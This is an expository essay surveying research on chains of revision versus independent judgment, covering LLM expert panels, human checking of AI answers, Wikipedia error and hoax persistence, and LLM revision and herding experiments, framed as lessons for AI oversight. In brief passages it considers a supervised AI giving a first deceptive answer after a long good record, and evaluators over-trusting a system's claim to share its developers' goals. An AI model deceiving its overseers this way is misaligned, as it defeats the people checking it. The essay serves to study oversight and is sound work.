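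When everyone can see a central figure's answer, the group moves towards it, whether it is good or bad. A chain has a similar weakness because each participant briefly takes the central position, and the first does so before anyone can correct them. Frey and van de Rijt's sequential voters had no round in which to judge alone first, which may help explain why early mistakes did so much damage.

### Panels made of language models

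Delphi studies usually take months, and the experts can be expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (T. Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the panel with five copies of a language model, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The five first answer separately and give reasons. Another copy then writes an anonymous summary, and the five answer again.

Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels to predict how often various AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average score of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

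However, those predictions came from a single round, in which the five copies each answered and Lorenz and Fritz averaged the results. Their success supports averaging independent answers, but it doesn't show whether revision helps. Lorenz and Fritz ran a second round only when they reproduced three studies of human experts, on questions such as how much language models would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. The panels' answers changed in that round, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they improved because nobody knows the true answers to those questions.

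On the ransomware questions, different personas running on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and feedback reduced this to 0.5. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. An organiser who used only one model would see five expert personas agree almost perfectly, even though changing the model would shift their answers nearly nine times as much as changing the persona.

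Each panel consisted of copies of a single model with different job titles. The titles created only a little disagreement, and most of it disappeared after one round of feedback. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread in the first round and the gap between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. GPT-5.1 and Claude never saw each other's estimates, so the result does not show whether different models resist each other's arguments.

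Human panels kept more of their disagreement. On the measure Lorenz and Fritz used for the ransomware study, the spread among human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55, while the spread in Claude's panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19. GPT-5.1's panel started at 0.10 and ended at 0.08, so it had little disagreement to lose. Separate human panels can also differ a great deal. In another of the reproduced studies, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.

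A private first round can't fix a mistake that most of the panel makes independently, as happened in the ransomware study. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five copies on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. The feedback then presented this mistake as the majority view, and the second round did not remove it. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, the low estimates disappeared.

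The panellists shared this error, so answering separately did not protect against it. Reading the reasons helped here because the researchers were trying to explain a strange number, which none of the panellists had been asked to do.

### People who check an AI's answer

People who check an AI system's answer often know that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* examines how knowing this affects their judgment, starting with some encouraging earlier results.

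In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that careful questioning of the model had helped. Gabriel Recchia and his co-authors reanalyzed 399 of these conversations, all about factual questions. People who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. On a second task, with questions about long stories, the number of messages made no difference.

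Recchia's team suspects that people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows them. With this strategy, the person scores 79%, better than the model alone, without checking any of the model's answers. If the model improves to 99%, the score becomes 99.3%, and the person can't detect any of the remaining errors. The message counts are only indirect evidence of this, since people may also talk for longer when a question is hard.

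The team then ran two experiments of its own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw the model's arguments for each option reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people much more time and had them make a private judgment first. The team hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. Then they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and the researchers told them the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They adjusted the slider, spent about 20 minutes researching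 the question online, and gave a final judgment. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

After their research, the participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. If they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave, they would have been right 75% of the time.

They learned something from their research, because they moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But even when the answer was wrong, their confidence in it rose when they saw it and again after they researched it. Many treated a failure to find any contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

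A search that finds no problem with an answer is some evidence that the answer is right, but that evidence may be very weak. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds no problem, the chance that the model is right rises only from 75% to 79%. The searches in this experiment may well have been that weak. Experts reviewed the research questions GPT-4 had suggested for its twelve wrong answers and thought only 39% of the questions would point a non-expert in the right direction.

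These participants recorded their own view first and still came to trust wrong answers. One likely reason is that they had no strong view to begin with. Their average starting position was equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 54%, barely better than chance. In Dalkey's panels, private first judgments helped because some people knew more than others and held on to what they knew, which people who start with no opinion cannot do.

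The experiment can't show whether a private judgment helped, because everyone gave one. To find out, researchers would have to ask some people for their own view first and show others the AI's answer straight away. They would also need people who know enough about the subject to be right on their own reasonably often.

Hiding the answer may not make a judgment fully independent. Recchia's team points out that evaluators often have a good idea of a system's answer before they see it. For example, an evaluator asked whether a powerful AI system shares its developers' goals can guess that the system's answer will be yes. If the system has also been right about almost everything else, the evaluator may be inclined to believe that answer before checking it.

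## Whether open editing finds early errors in time

Participants in that experiment had about 20 minutes to research each question before giving a final judgment. Almost anyone can correct a Wikipedia article at any time, so no version is final. People have been making these corrections since January 2001, which makes Wikipedia a long-running test of whether editors correct the errors in a shared text. How long corrections take also matters, because people rely on articles that still contain errors.

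### What a Wikipedia editor can see

Wikipedia's editors see much more than the revisers in Mayer and Heck's experiments did. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) describes the site's editing tools. Every article has a history page that lists each earlier version with its date, author and any comment. An editor can compare versions or restore an old one, which is called reverting. Editors can argue about a change on a discussion page. One list shows the latest edits across the whole site, and editors can put articles on a watchlist that alerts them to any change. Many statements have a citation, so a doubtful editor can check the source.

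Reverting removes one weakness of a chain. When someone overwrites a correct answer, a later editor only has to notice that the earlier version was better, rather than rediscover the answer.

Editors also choose what to work on. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) estimated how often readers saw each word on English Wikipedia and worked out who wrote it. The most active 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, wrote 44% of the words that readers saw. Most other people left most articles alone, as novices ideally do in a chain, though frequent editing doesn't prove expertise.

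A complete edit history helps only if somebody checks it. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin with text calling him a college student and a frequent liar. The next day, someone deleted the false text but forgot to restore the introduction. The article no longer looked vandalised, and it went through five more revisions before an editor repaired it fully in February 2006.

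### Errors planted on purpose

Several people have tested Wikipedia by planting errors and timing the repairs. In 2004, the academic Alexander Halavais planted 13 errors in 13 articles, some obvious and some subtle, and planned to fix any that remained after a couple of weeks. Editors fixed all 13 within hours, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers* (2004). Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) includes two of the subtler errors, which were that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing.

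All 13 errors were caught, but they may not be 13 separate tests because they came from one person. An editor who catches one can look up what else the same user has changed. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) describes how the philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to make his errors harder to link to one another when he planted them in articles about philosophers in 2007.

The raw data in Magnus's *Fibs in Wikipedia* cover 36 false statements. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15 and marked three as needing a citation, but did nothing about the other 18. Two editors each removed three errors in a row within a few minutes, so the 15 removals were not all separate discoveries. Sixteen of the 18 responses came within the first nine hours, and the other two came in the remaining 39.

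Some of the claims that editors removed fastest were lurid. One that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard lasted two minutes, while a dull claim about Berkeley's lost drafts survived the whole test. Plausibility doesn't fully explain which claims survived, because editors took only three minutes to remove a fairly believable claim that Foucault had painted in art therapy, yet left one about admirers passing around Kant's poems.

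Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results", although both Wikipedia and its community had changed. Neither test shows how long the uncorrected claims would have lasted. The Wikipedia critic Gregory Kohs ran an experiment for months, planting errors in 30 articles. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes his main result, that 63% of the errors lasted for weeks or months. Results like these depend heavily on which errors the tester invents, so neither Halavais's 100% nor Kohs's 37% is the repair rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

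### Most errors last minutes and a few last years

Volunteers who watch the list of new edits usually remove vandalism quickly. The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes a study in which the median act of vandalism lasted four minutes. The volunteers catch most blatant cases within seconds. Whatever they miss stays until an ordinary reader or editor comes across it, which can take a very long time.

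The median alone is misleading because some versions last far longer than most. Viégas and colleagues found 3,574 edits up to May 2003 that had deleted at least 90% of an article. Half of the resulting versions lasted less than 2.8 minutes, but the average was 7.7 days, nearly 4,000 times as long. Some of those deletions were well meant, but the gap was also large among 47 that left an obscenity behind, which lasted a median of 1.7 minutes and an average of 1.8 days.

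Hoax articles show the same pattern over a longer period. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that editors had deleted as hoaxes. Volunteers inspect nearly every new article within a day of its creation and catch most hoaxes this way.

| Time since inspection | Share of hoaxes flagged | Still undetected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 100 |
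| 1 day | 92% | 80 |
| 1 week | 94% | 60 |
| 1 month | 96% | 40 |
| 1 year | 99% | 10 |

Only half of the hoaxes that survive their first day are caught within the next month, and 18% last at least another year. The longer a hoax has lasted, the longer it is likely to remain, because the hoaxes that are easy to spot have already been removed.

The few hoaxes that go undetected for a long time cause most of the harm. Suppose 99 hoaxes last an hour each and one lasts a year. The median hoax lasts an hour, but the year-long one accounts for about 99% of the total time that hoaxes are online. In Kumar and colleagues' data, long-lived hoaxes had slightly fewer readers per day than short-lived ones but more in total, and 24 of them had over 10,000 views. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's official "good article" status for about five years.

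Priedhorsky and colleagues measured damage by how many people saw it. They identified about 2.1 million incidents between 2002 and 2006, including vandalism, deletions and false information. Editors repaired 42% of the incidents before about the second view. But 11% lasted beyond 100 views, and 1,260 incidents, or 0.06%, lasted beyond 10,000. By October 2006, about one view in 150 was of a damaged article.

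An error that many people see can still take a long time to fix. In early 2006, someone deleted all the text of the Wikipedia article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours while readers opened it about 120,000 times. The article was the top Google result for the word, but people edited it only about once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation across Wikipedia between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it. An AI company therefore can't assume that an answer has been checked well just because many people use it.

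All these figures are too optimistic, because they count only errors that somebody eventually caught. When Kumar and colleagues ran an automatic hoax detector over Wikipedia's history, it found an article about a fictitious popcorn entrepreneur that had survived for almost seven years.

An error that goes uncorrected can also gain sources that appear to support it. In 2011, a prankster edited Wikipedia to credit a university friend with inventing the toaster. Inverse uses the case to explain how false claims can spread. A journalist repeats an unsourced claim from Wikipedia, and a later editor cites the journalist's article as the source, so anyone who checks the citation finds apparent confirmation. An Aboriginal god invented in another hoax ended up in a nonfiction book.

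### Why vandalism is a poor guide to plausible mistakes

A wrong date is harder to notice than a blank article. Priedhorsky and colleagues asked three judges to classify 308 damaged passages that later editors had reverted. At least one judge saw a mass deletion in 31 of them, and all three agreed on 23. At least one saw misinformation in 126, but all three agreed on only 28. The judges disagreed even though they knew that every edit had been reverted and had often spent a minute or two researching the topic.

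In an article about social custom, one editor, probably in good faith, changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only "inside" fits the article. Most visitors come to learn about the subject, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake.

Retracted research provides a cleaner test because the journal has already announced that something is wrong, so editors don't have to work it out. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. About 52% were added before the retraction, and another 20% were added afterwards without a warning. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a warning to the article's main text. This is a strict definition of repair because it excludes warnings that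 appear only in the reference list, but most readers never look there.

In cascade theory, one new public fact can be enough to end a run of mistakes. These citations show that publishing the fact may not be enough, because somebody also has to connect it to each place where the mistake appears. A program called RetractionBot helps by flagging affected citations, and editors repaired flagged citations faster. They were slower to repair citations of papers that academics had cited often. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to challenge a source that seems authoritative, but these are correlations and could have other explanations.

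A reviser who sees one article may also have no way of knowing that another contradicts it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a tool for finding such cases. A language model takes a statement, searches the rest of Wikipedia for possible contradictions, and shows the evidence to a person. In one example, a French nobleman received a dukedom in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title from 1492, the year he was born.

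The researchers ran 700 randomly chosen facts through CLAIRE. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something else on English Wikipedia. That implies between 38 million and 122 million such facts across the encyclopedia. The 3.3% isn't quite an error rate, because a fact that contradicts another may be the correct one, and the figure leaves out mistakes that no other article contradicts.

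CLAIRE also helped eight experienced editors find 64.7% more contradictions per hour. They spent half an hour searching one article with the tool and half an hour searching another without it. The trial was tiny, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. A person still has to check what the tool flags, since nearly half of the 44 facts it flagged turned out to be fine.

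### Hoaxes that look like real articles

Hoaxers try to make false articles look credible, whereas a plausible mistake may be unintentional. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a successful hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was often the longer of the two.

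A computer program got 86% of the same pairs right. Given only the visible features of the articles, such as length and number of links, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. It did well because it could also use information from outside the article, such as the author's editing record and how often other articles had mentioned the subject. If the same is true of AI-written answers, checking how the AI produced a polished answer may reveal more than rereading it.

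Hoaxers can also fake some of this outside evidence. When another article already mentioned the subject of a successful hoax, the mention was less than an hour old in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for real subjects. Kumar and colleagues suspect that hoaxers often planted these mentions themselves.

### First versions tend to stay

Early text can also persist without being wrong. Viégas and colleagues observed that the first text in an article tends to survive longer than later additions. This could be anchoring, but the first author may also write down the basic facts, which nobody needs to change.

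A first version can discourage people from contributing. On Wikipedia, a link to a missing article is red, and Slate's *The Wikipedia Battle Over Really Short Articles* (2017) explains that editors see red links as invitations to write. Once someone creates even a very short article, the link turns blue and the topic may seem covered. Such articles can stay short for years.

OpenStreetMap offers better evidence because an oversight gave US counties different starting maps. When its organisers loaded US census maps into it, about 60% of counties received a complete map and the rest a less complete one. Nagaraj compared the two groups in *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities*, using data on more than 350 million contributions. The counties that started with more complete maps later attracted significantly fewer contributions, and their maps had lower long-term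 quality.

A fuller map leaves less to add, which could explain why people contributed less but not why quality was lower. Nagaraj argues that people feel less ownership of a map they did not start. But densely populated cities benefited from the extra data, and committed mappers kept contributing. Wikipedia articles also tend to attract more editing as they grow, so a fuller start doesn't always put people off. Still, the study gave evidence on a question that mappers had long argued about. Ramm (2017) recalled in *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"* that some had expected imported data to kick-start local communities and others had expected it to stunt them. By 2017, mappers were having the same argument about machine-generated map data.

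None of these projects has a comparison group that worked independently. Greg Little and colleagues created one in 2010 with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some workers improved the previous worker's text, while others started from scratch. Both groups described pictures, thought of names for companies and deciphered blurred text. Building on earlier work raised average quality on all three tasks, although the difference for blurred text could have been due to chance.

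Starting afresh produced more varied answers, which helps when someone is choosing a company name and needs one excellent suggestion, not a high average. Variety also helps with blurred text, because the organiser can compare several independent readings. In the chains, a poor early guess sometimes misled later workers. A wrong reading of one phrase suggests a wrong meaning for the whole passage, and the next person then looks for words that fit that meaning. Everyone could check the blurred image, but the earlier reading influenced what they saw in it.

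### Articles written by AI

Language models can now write the first version of an article in seconds. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators immediately delete a page if it is clear that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. The signs include references to works that don't exist and remarks addressed to the person who prompted the model.

This rule catches careless text, much as the volunteers who watch new edits catch vandalism. It does little to catch a tidy article with real references and a wrong date. Length, links and formatting made hoaxes more convincing to human raters, and a language model can easily produce all three.

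In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. It opened with about 885,000 articles, some closely based on Wikipedia's. Readers could not edit the articles, but they could report errors. xAI soon added a way to suggest changes, which Grok accepted or rejected.

That arrangement is more like an AI oversight chain than like Wikipedia. If Grok wrote a false statement because of something it learned in training, it may reject the correction for the same reason. A Wikipedia editor whose correction is rejected can take the dispute to the discussion page, where other people can weigh the evidence. An outsider would have difficulty planting errors in Grokipedia, but could submit corrections for a sample of known errors, along with some false corrections, and count how many of each Grok accepts.

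### Which safeguards an AI oversight chain would have

An AI oversight chain can easily keep records as Wikipedia does, with software that stores every version of an answer alongside each reviser's reasons and can restore any version. Designers sometimes hide this record from the next referee, as in the proof-writing system Rethlas, so that earlier verdicts can't influence it. But a referee that sees only the latest draft can't tell whether it has lost something important, as Wikipedia's Daniel Baldwin article lost its introduction. A system could use some referees that see only the current draft and others that compare it with earlier ones.

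AI revisers could also provide the attention that Wikipedia lacks. Priedhorsky and colleagues proposed having people review every edit within seconds. In 2007, checking each edit once, at 30 seconds per edit, would have required 28,000 volunteers working five minutes a day. Language models could routinely check every edit and also search thousands of documents for contradictions. How much they would catch depends on whether they notice errors that the author missed.

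Reputation is harder to copy in AI oversight. About 60% of people whose hoaxes failed inspection had registered within the previous hour, compared with 25% of those whose hoaxes succeeded and about 3% of people who wrote legitimate articles. Editors can therefore be wary of new accounts. An AI system under supervision would probably have a long record of good answers, and that record would give no warning of its first deceptive one.

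Wikipedia's editors also have different knowledge and choose articles they care about, so someone who knows Japanese may eventually read the article about *uchi*. In an AI chain, the designer assigns the revisers, who may all be copies of one model. Wikipedia's claims are also supposed to rest on published sources. Revisers checking a proof can similarly consult references or a proof checker, but they may have no source for checking a plan for a new kind of AI research.

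Above all, Wikipedia has no deadline for correcting errors. An editor can delete a hoax after seven years and the article is then correct, but an overseer has to decide at some point whether to act on an answer. If a company has already released a model based on a faulty safety analysis, correcting the analysis later won't undo the release.

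## Whether language models repair more answers than they spoil

Language models can check every edit, but they may also replace right answers with wrong ones. In the simple model of a chain, accuracy tends towards b/(b + h), where b is the chance that a reviser repairs a wrong answer and h is the chance that it spoils a right one. Several recent experiments measure these rates or similar ones.

### What unanimous peers do to an answer

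Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven test sets. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers either all gave the correct answer or all gave the same wrong one, except in the mixed condition, where three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

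| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all peers correct | b/(b + h), mixed peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% | 71% |
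| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% | 68% |

The rate of harmful revision rose by 47 percentage points when a model's peers all gave the same wrong answer, while the rate of beneficial revision rose by only 19 points when they all gave the correct one. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The contrast comes partly from the baseline, where mixed peers already gave the correct answer three of the six votes. This kept harmful revision low and beneficial revision high. The gap between the two unanimous conditions is much smaller, at 62.9% against 51.5%. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, and slightly more often when the group was right.

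Qu and colleagues also caution that the two rates come from different questions. A model can spoil only the answers it got right alone and repair only those it got wrong, and the questions it got wrong are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons for their answers. Seeing six peers answer "B" may make a model doubt itself without helping it see why B is correct.

For the same reasons, the 68% in the table is only an illustration. The formula assumes that both rates stay constant over many rounds, but each model revised only once. The researchers also ensured that the correct answer always had the most votes, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown. Individual models vary widely around the average, from 23% for Gemma to 93% for Qwen.

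The unanimous conditions show how reliable peers would need to be for a model to repair as many answers as it spoils. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time alone and then sees six unanimous peers. Suppose also that the peers are equally likely to be right whether or not the model is, and that correct peers never spoil a right answer. At the average rates in the table, the peers would need to be right about 83% of the time.

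The models also reacted to cues that carried little information about the answer. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25% of their answers, so asking again may be enough to cause many revisions. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revision to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision to 30.4%. People placing cities on a map had given such labels much less attention.

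Two common prompts did not fix the problem. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful revision only when all the peers were wrong. Asking them to reflect before giving a final answer made them less willing to change any answer, right or wrong.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

A revision is beneficial only if the reviser changes a wrong answer and the new answer is correct. If a reviser changes 40% of wrong answers and a quarter of the replacements are correct, b is 10%. Telling the reviser to be more suspicious might double the share of wrong answers it changes, but it would probably also make it change more right answers.

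*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured the two parts separately, testing five models on mathematics and science questions. In one procedure, three copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed its own answer once. The table shows some results from the first procedure.

| Model and test | Answers changed per step | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy, first round to last |
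|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, school arithmetic problems | 11.9% | 94% | 42.0% to 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, hard mathematics | 13.4% | 80% | 67.4% to 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 9.2% | 79% | 75.9% to 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 21.0% | 84% | 36.7% to 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science | 1.7% | 53% | 68.6% to 74.1% |

Across 14 combinations of model, test and procedure, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong after the change. Most of these had also been wrong before it, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 improved by more than eight points on competition mathematics even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong.

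This pattern can only arise when a question has more than two possible answers, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always corrects it. A proof can be wrong in many ways, so a reviser that often notices errors may still rarely produce a valid proof. An overseer could still use such a reviser to flag errors, as long as someone else corrects them.

Models differed widely in how often they changed their answers. On the hard mathematics questions, GPT-4.1 changed its answer about seven times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two began with similar accuracy. A chain's repair rate therefore depends partly on how readily its models revise their answers, as well as on how many mistakes there are to find.

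Nilayam and colleagues count every changed answer as a detection, so their figures don't show whether a model found a mistake or just recalculated and got a different number. They report that fewer than 2% of changes affected a right answer. If that holds for the small Llama model, it spoiled at most eight answers, far too few to explain the nine-point fall in its accuracy. The count of changes leaves out answers that the scoring program could not read, and these may account for the difference.

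### Errors in longer texts

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, followed individual claims through chains of two or three language models writing about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split each text into claims, compared them with reference facts, and gave the text a hallucination score from 0 (well supported) to 1.

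In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. They conclude that revision removes unsupported claims but also some correct detail.

Their own figures suggest another explanation for part of the fall in score. GPT-5.3's average score across all the chains exactly equals the average score in first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly equals the score in last position. Evidently GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, and LLaMA always wrote last in the longer chains. The score could therefore have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims even when it has no earlier draft to improve.

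The researchers also tried all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two effects. Chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model matters a great deal. But GPT-5.3 also scored about 0.09 lower in last position than in first, which suggests that revision accounts for somewhat more than half of the original fall of 0.15. The loss of accuracy seems to come from the model, because chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished with an accuracy of about 0.79, roughly what GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first.

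The claim-by-claim results are more encouraging. Between one text and the next, the reviser corrected 35% of the claims the researchers tracked and made another 19% less misleading. It left 21% unsupported, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In about 4% of cases it damaged or needlessly removed a correct claim. The rates b and h cannot be calculated from these figures, because they require separate totals for the right and wrong claims at each step. A language model also did part of the scoring, so a mistake it shared with the writers could have gone unnoticed.

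A single model that could look things up in external documents had a higher factual accuracy than the revision chain (0.815 versus 0.769), but a worse hallucination score.

### Chains against independent attempts

Three studies compare revision with independent attempts, and they seem to contradict each other.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, a Google DeepMind study, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent attempts did better than successive revisions on both mathematics and programming problems when each method produced the same number of solutions. The researchers used 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers, and 167 programming problems. In one condition, a model solved each problem several times from scratch, and the researchers took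 the most common answer in mathematics or the program that passed the most tests. In the other, the model revised its own solution up to seven times, and the researchers counted only the last version.

The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that independent attempts benefit from a vote. To test it, they gave the chains the same advantage by voting over all the versions, or by choosing the program that passed the most tests. This narrowed the gap in programming, where some chains had spoiled an early correct solution, but did not close it. The chains still did worse with an ideal selector, which always picked a correct answer if there was one, because they contained correct answers to fewer of the problems.

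The second explanation was that models get worse when they have more text to read. The researchers put irrelevant code, up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long, in front of each programming problem. Accuracy was 62.2% without the extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length alone was not the problem.

The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that models explore too little once they have seen an earlier answer. The models thought for much less time when revising, even though nobody had limited it. Successive versions were also more alike than independent solutions. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when it worked from scratch and 0.96 when it revised. Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row to a problem whose answer was 735, with nearly the same faulty argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth,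 seventh and eighth solutions, although it was told each time that its code had failed a test.

This resembles anchoring, although the researchers call it "laziness". It also weakens the usual argument that revising an answer is easier than writing one. If the earlier answer rests on the wrong idea, small repairs will never lead the reviser to the right one. In mathematics, simply asking for another answer worked better than asking the model to look for problems in the previous answer and improve it.

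*The Sequential Edge* found nearly the reverse. Both studies used the 2025 AIME problems and models from the Qwen3 family, so the task can't explain the conflict. The main difference seems to be that *The Sequential Edge* limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, and a hard competition problem can easily require more. An independent attempt that reaches the limit is wasted, but a chain of revisions can continue from the unfinished work, so six steps amount to one attempt with up to six times as many tokens.

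The results fit this explanation. With six attempts on each side, revision led by an average of 25 points on the 2025 competition problems and 19 points on the 2024 ones, but by only 4 points on multiple-choice science questions, which probably need less written working. The largest gain, from 30.0% to 76.7%, was on the 2025 problems. Votes that gave more weight to later versions also did better than votes that favoured early ones, which would happen whether models were correcting mistakes or just finishing their work. The researchers did not report how many attempts ran out of space, so the explanation remains an inference.

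The DeepMind comparison has the opposite weakness. Both sides had the same number of solutions, but models generated less reasoning when revising, so the chains used less computation per solution.

A third study, *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. A model solved each mathematics problem eight times from scratch, then put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction without seeing the other seven. The researchers took the most common final answer. On a standard set of 500 problems, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 29.4%, for a plain vote over eight solutions, to 58.0%. A stronger model specialising in mathematics gained much less, rising from 79.0% to 81.6%.

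The plain vote used eight calls to the model per problem, while the combined method used those eight plus 96 more, or 13 times as many in total. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this difference in computation, but they suggest that more voting would have helped only a little because extra solutions soon repeat earlier ideas. On the 2024 competition problems, two solutions fell into about 1.2 groups of similar reasoning on average, and 32 solutions fell into only about 2.5.

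The written criticism contributed little, as in Anthropic's earlier work on harmful replies. The small model still reached 55.6% without the criticism, so nearly all the improvement came from rewriting.

| Study | What was equal on both sides | Which side had an advantage in computation | Source of the chain's answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Number of solutions | Independent attempts, because models thought less when revising | Last version, or a vote over all versions | Independent attempts |
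| *The Sequential Edge* | Maximum number of tokens written | Probably chains, which could continue unfinished work | Vote over all versions | Chains |
| Bilal and colleagues | Number of starting solutions | Refined solutions, with 13 times as many calls | Vote over eight separate chains | Refined solutions, in most cases |

A fairer test would give revision and fresh attempts the same total number of tokens and let each attempt run until the model had finished. None of the three studies did this, so the safest reading for now is that revision helps a model that has not finished its work or has made local slips, while fresh attempts help more when the whole approach is wrong. Combining the two is attractive for oversight because it protects against both problems. Eight chains that start separately are less likely to all be stuck with the same first mistake than eight revisers in one chain.

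### A Music Lab for language models

Most of these experiments involve only a few revisions. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues studied much longer sequences in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), using 13 language models to repeat the Music Lab experiments on song downloads. They generated 48 new songs and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each participant was a copy of a model with its own invented background and musical tastes. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

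For each model, 1,440 copies made their choices without seeing the others'. Another 16 groups of 720 copies chose in turn, seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Half of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other half saw the most popular first.

All 13 models followed the crowd. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent choices as it had moved people's downloads. When popular songs came first on the list, the models' shift was about four times as large as people's. With the songs in random order, for 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, and this was true of all 13 when popular songs came first.

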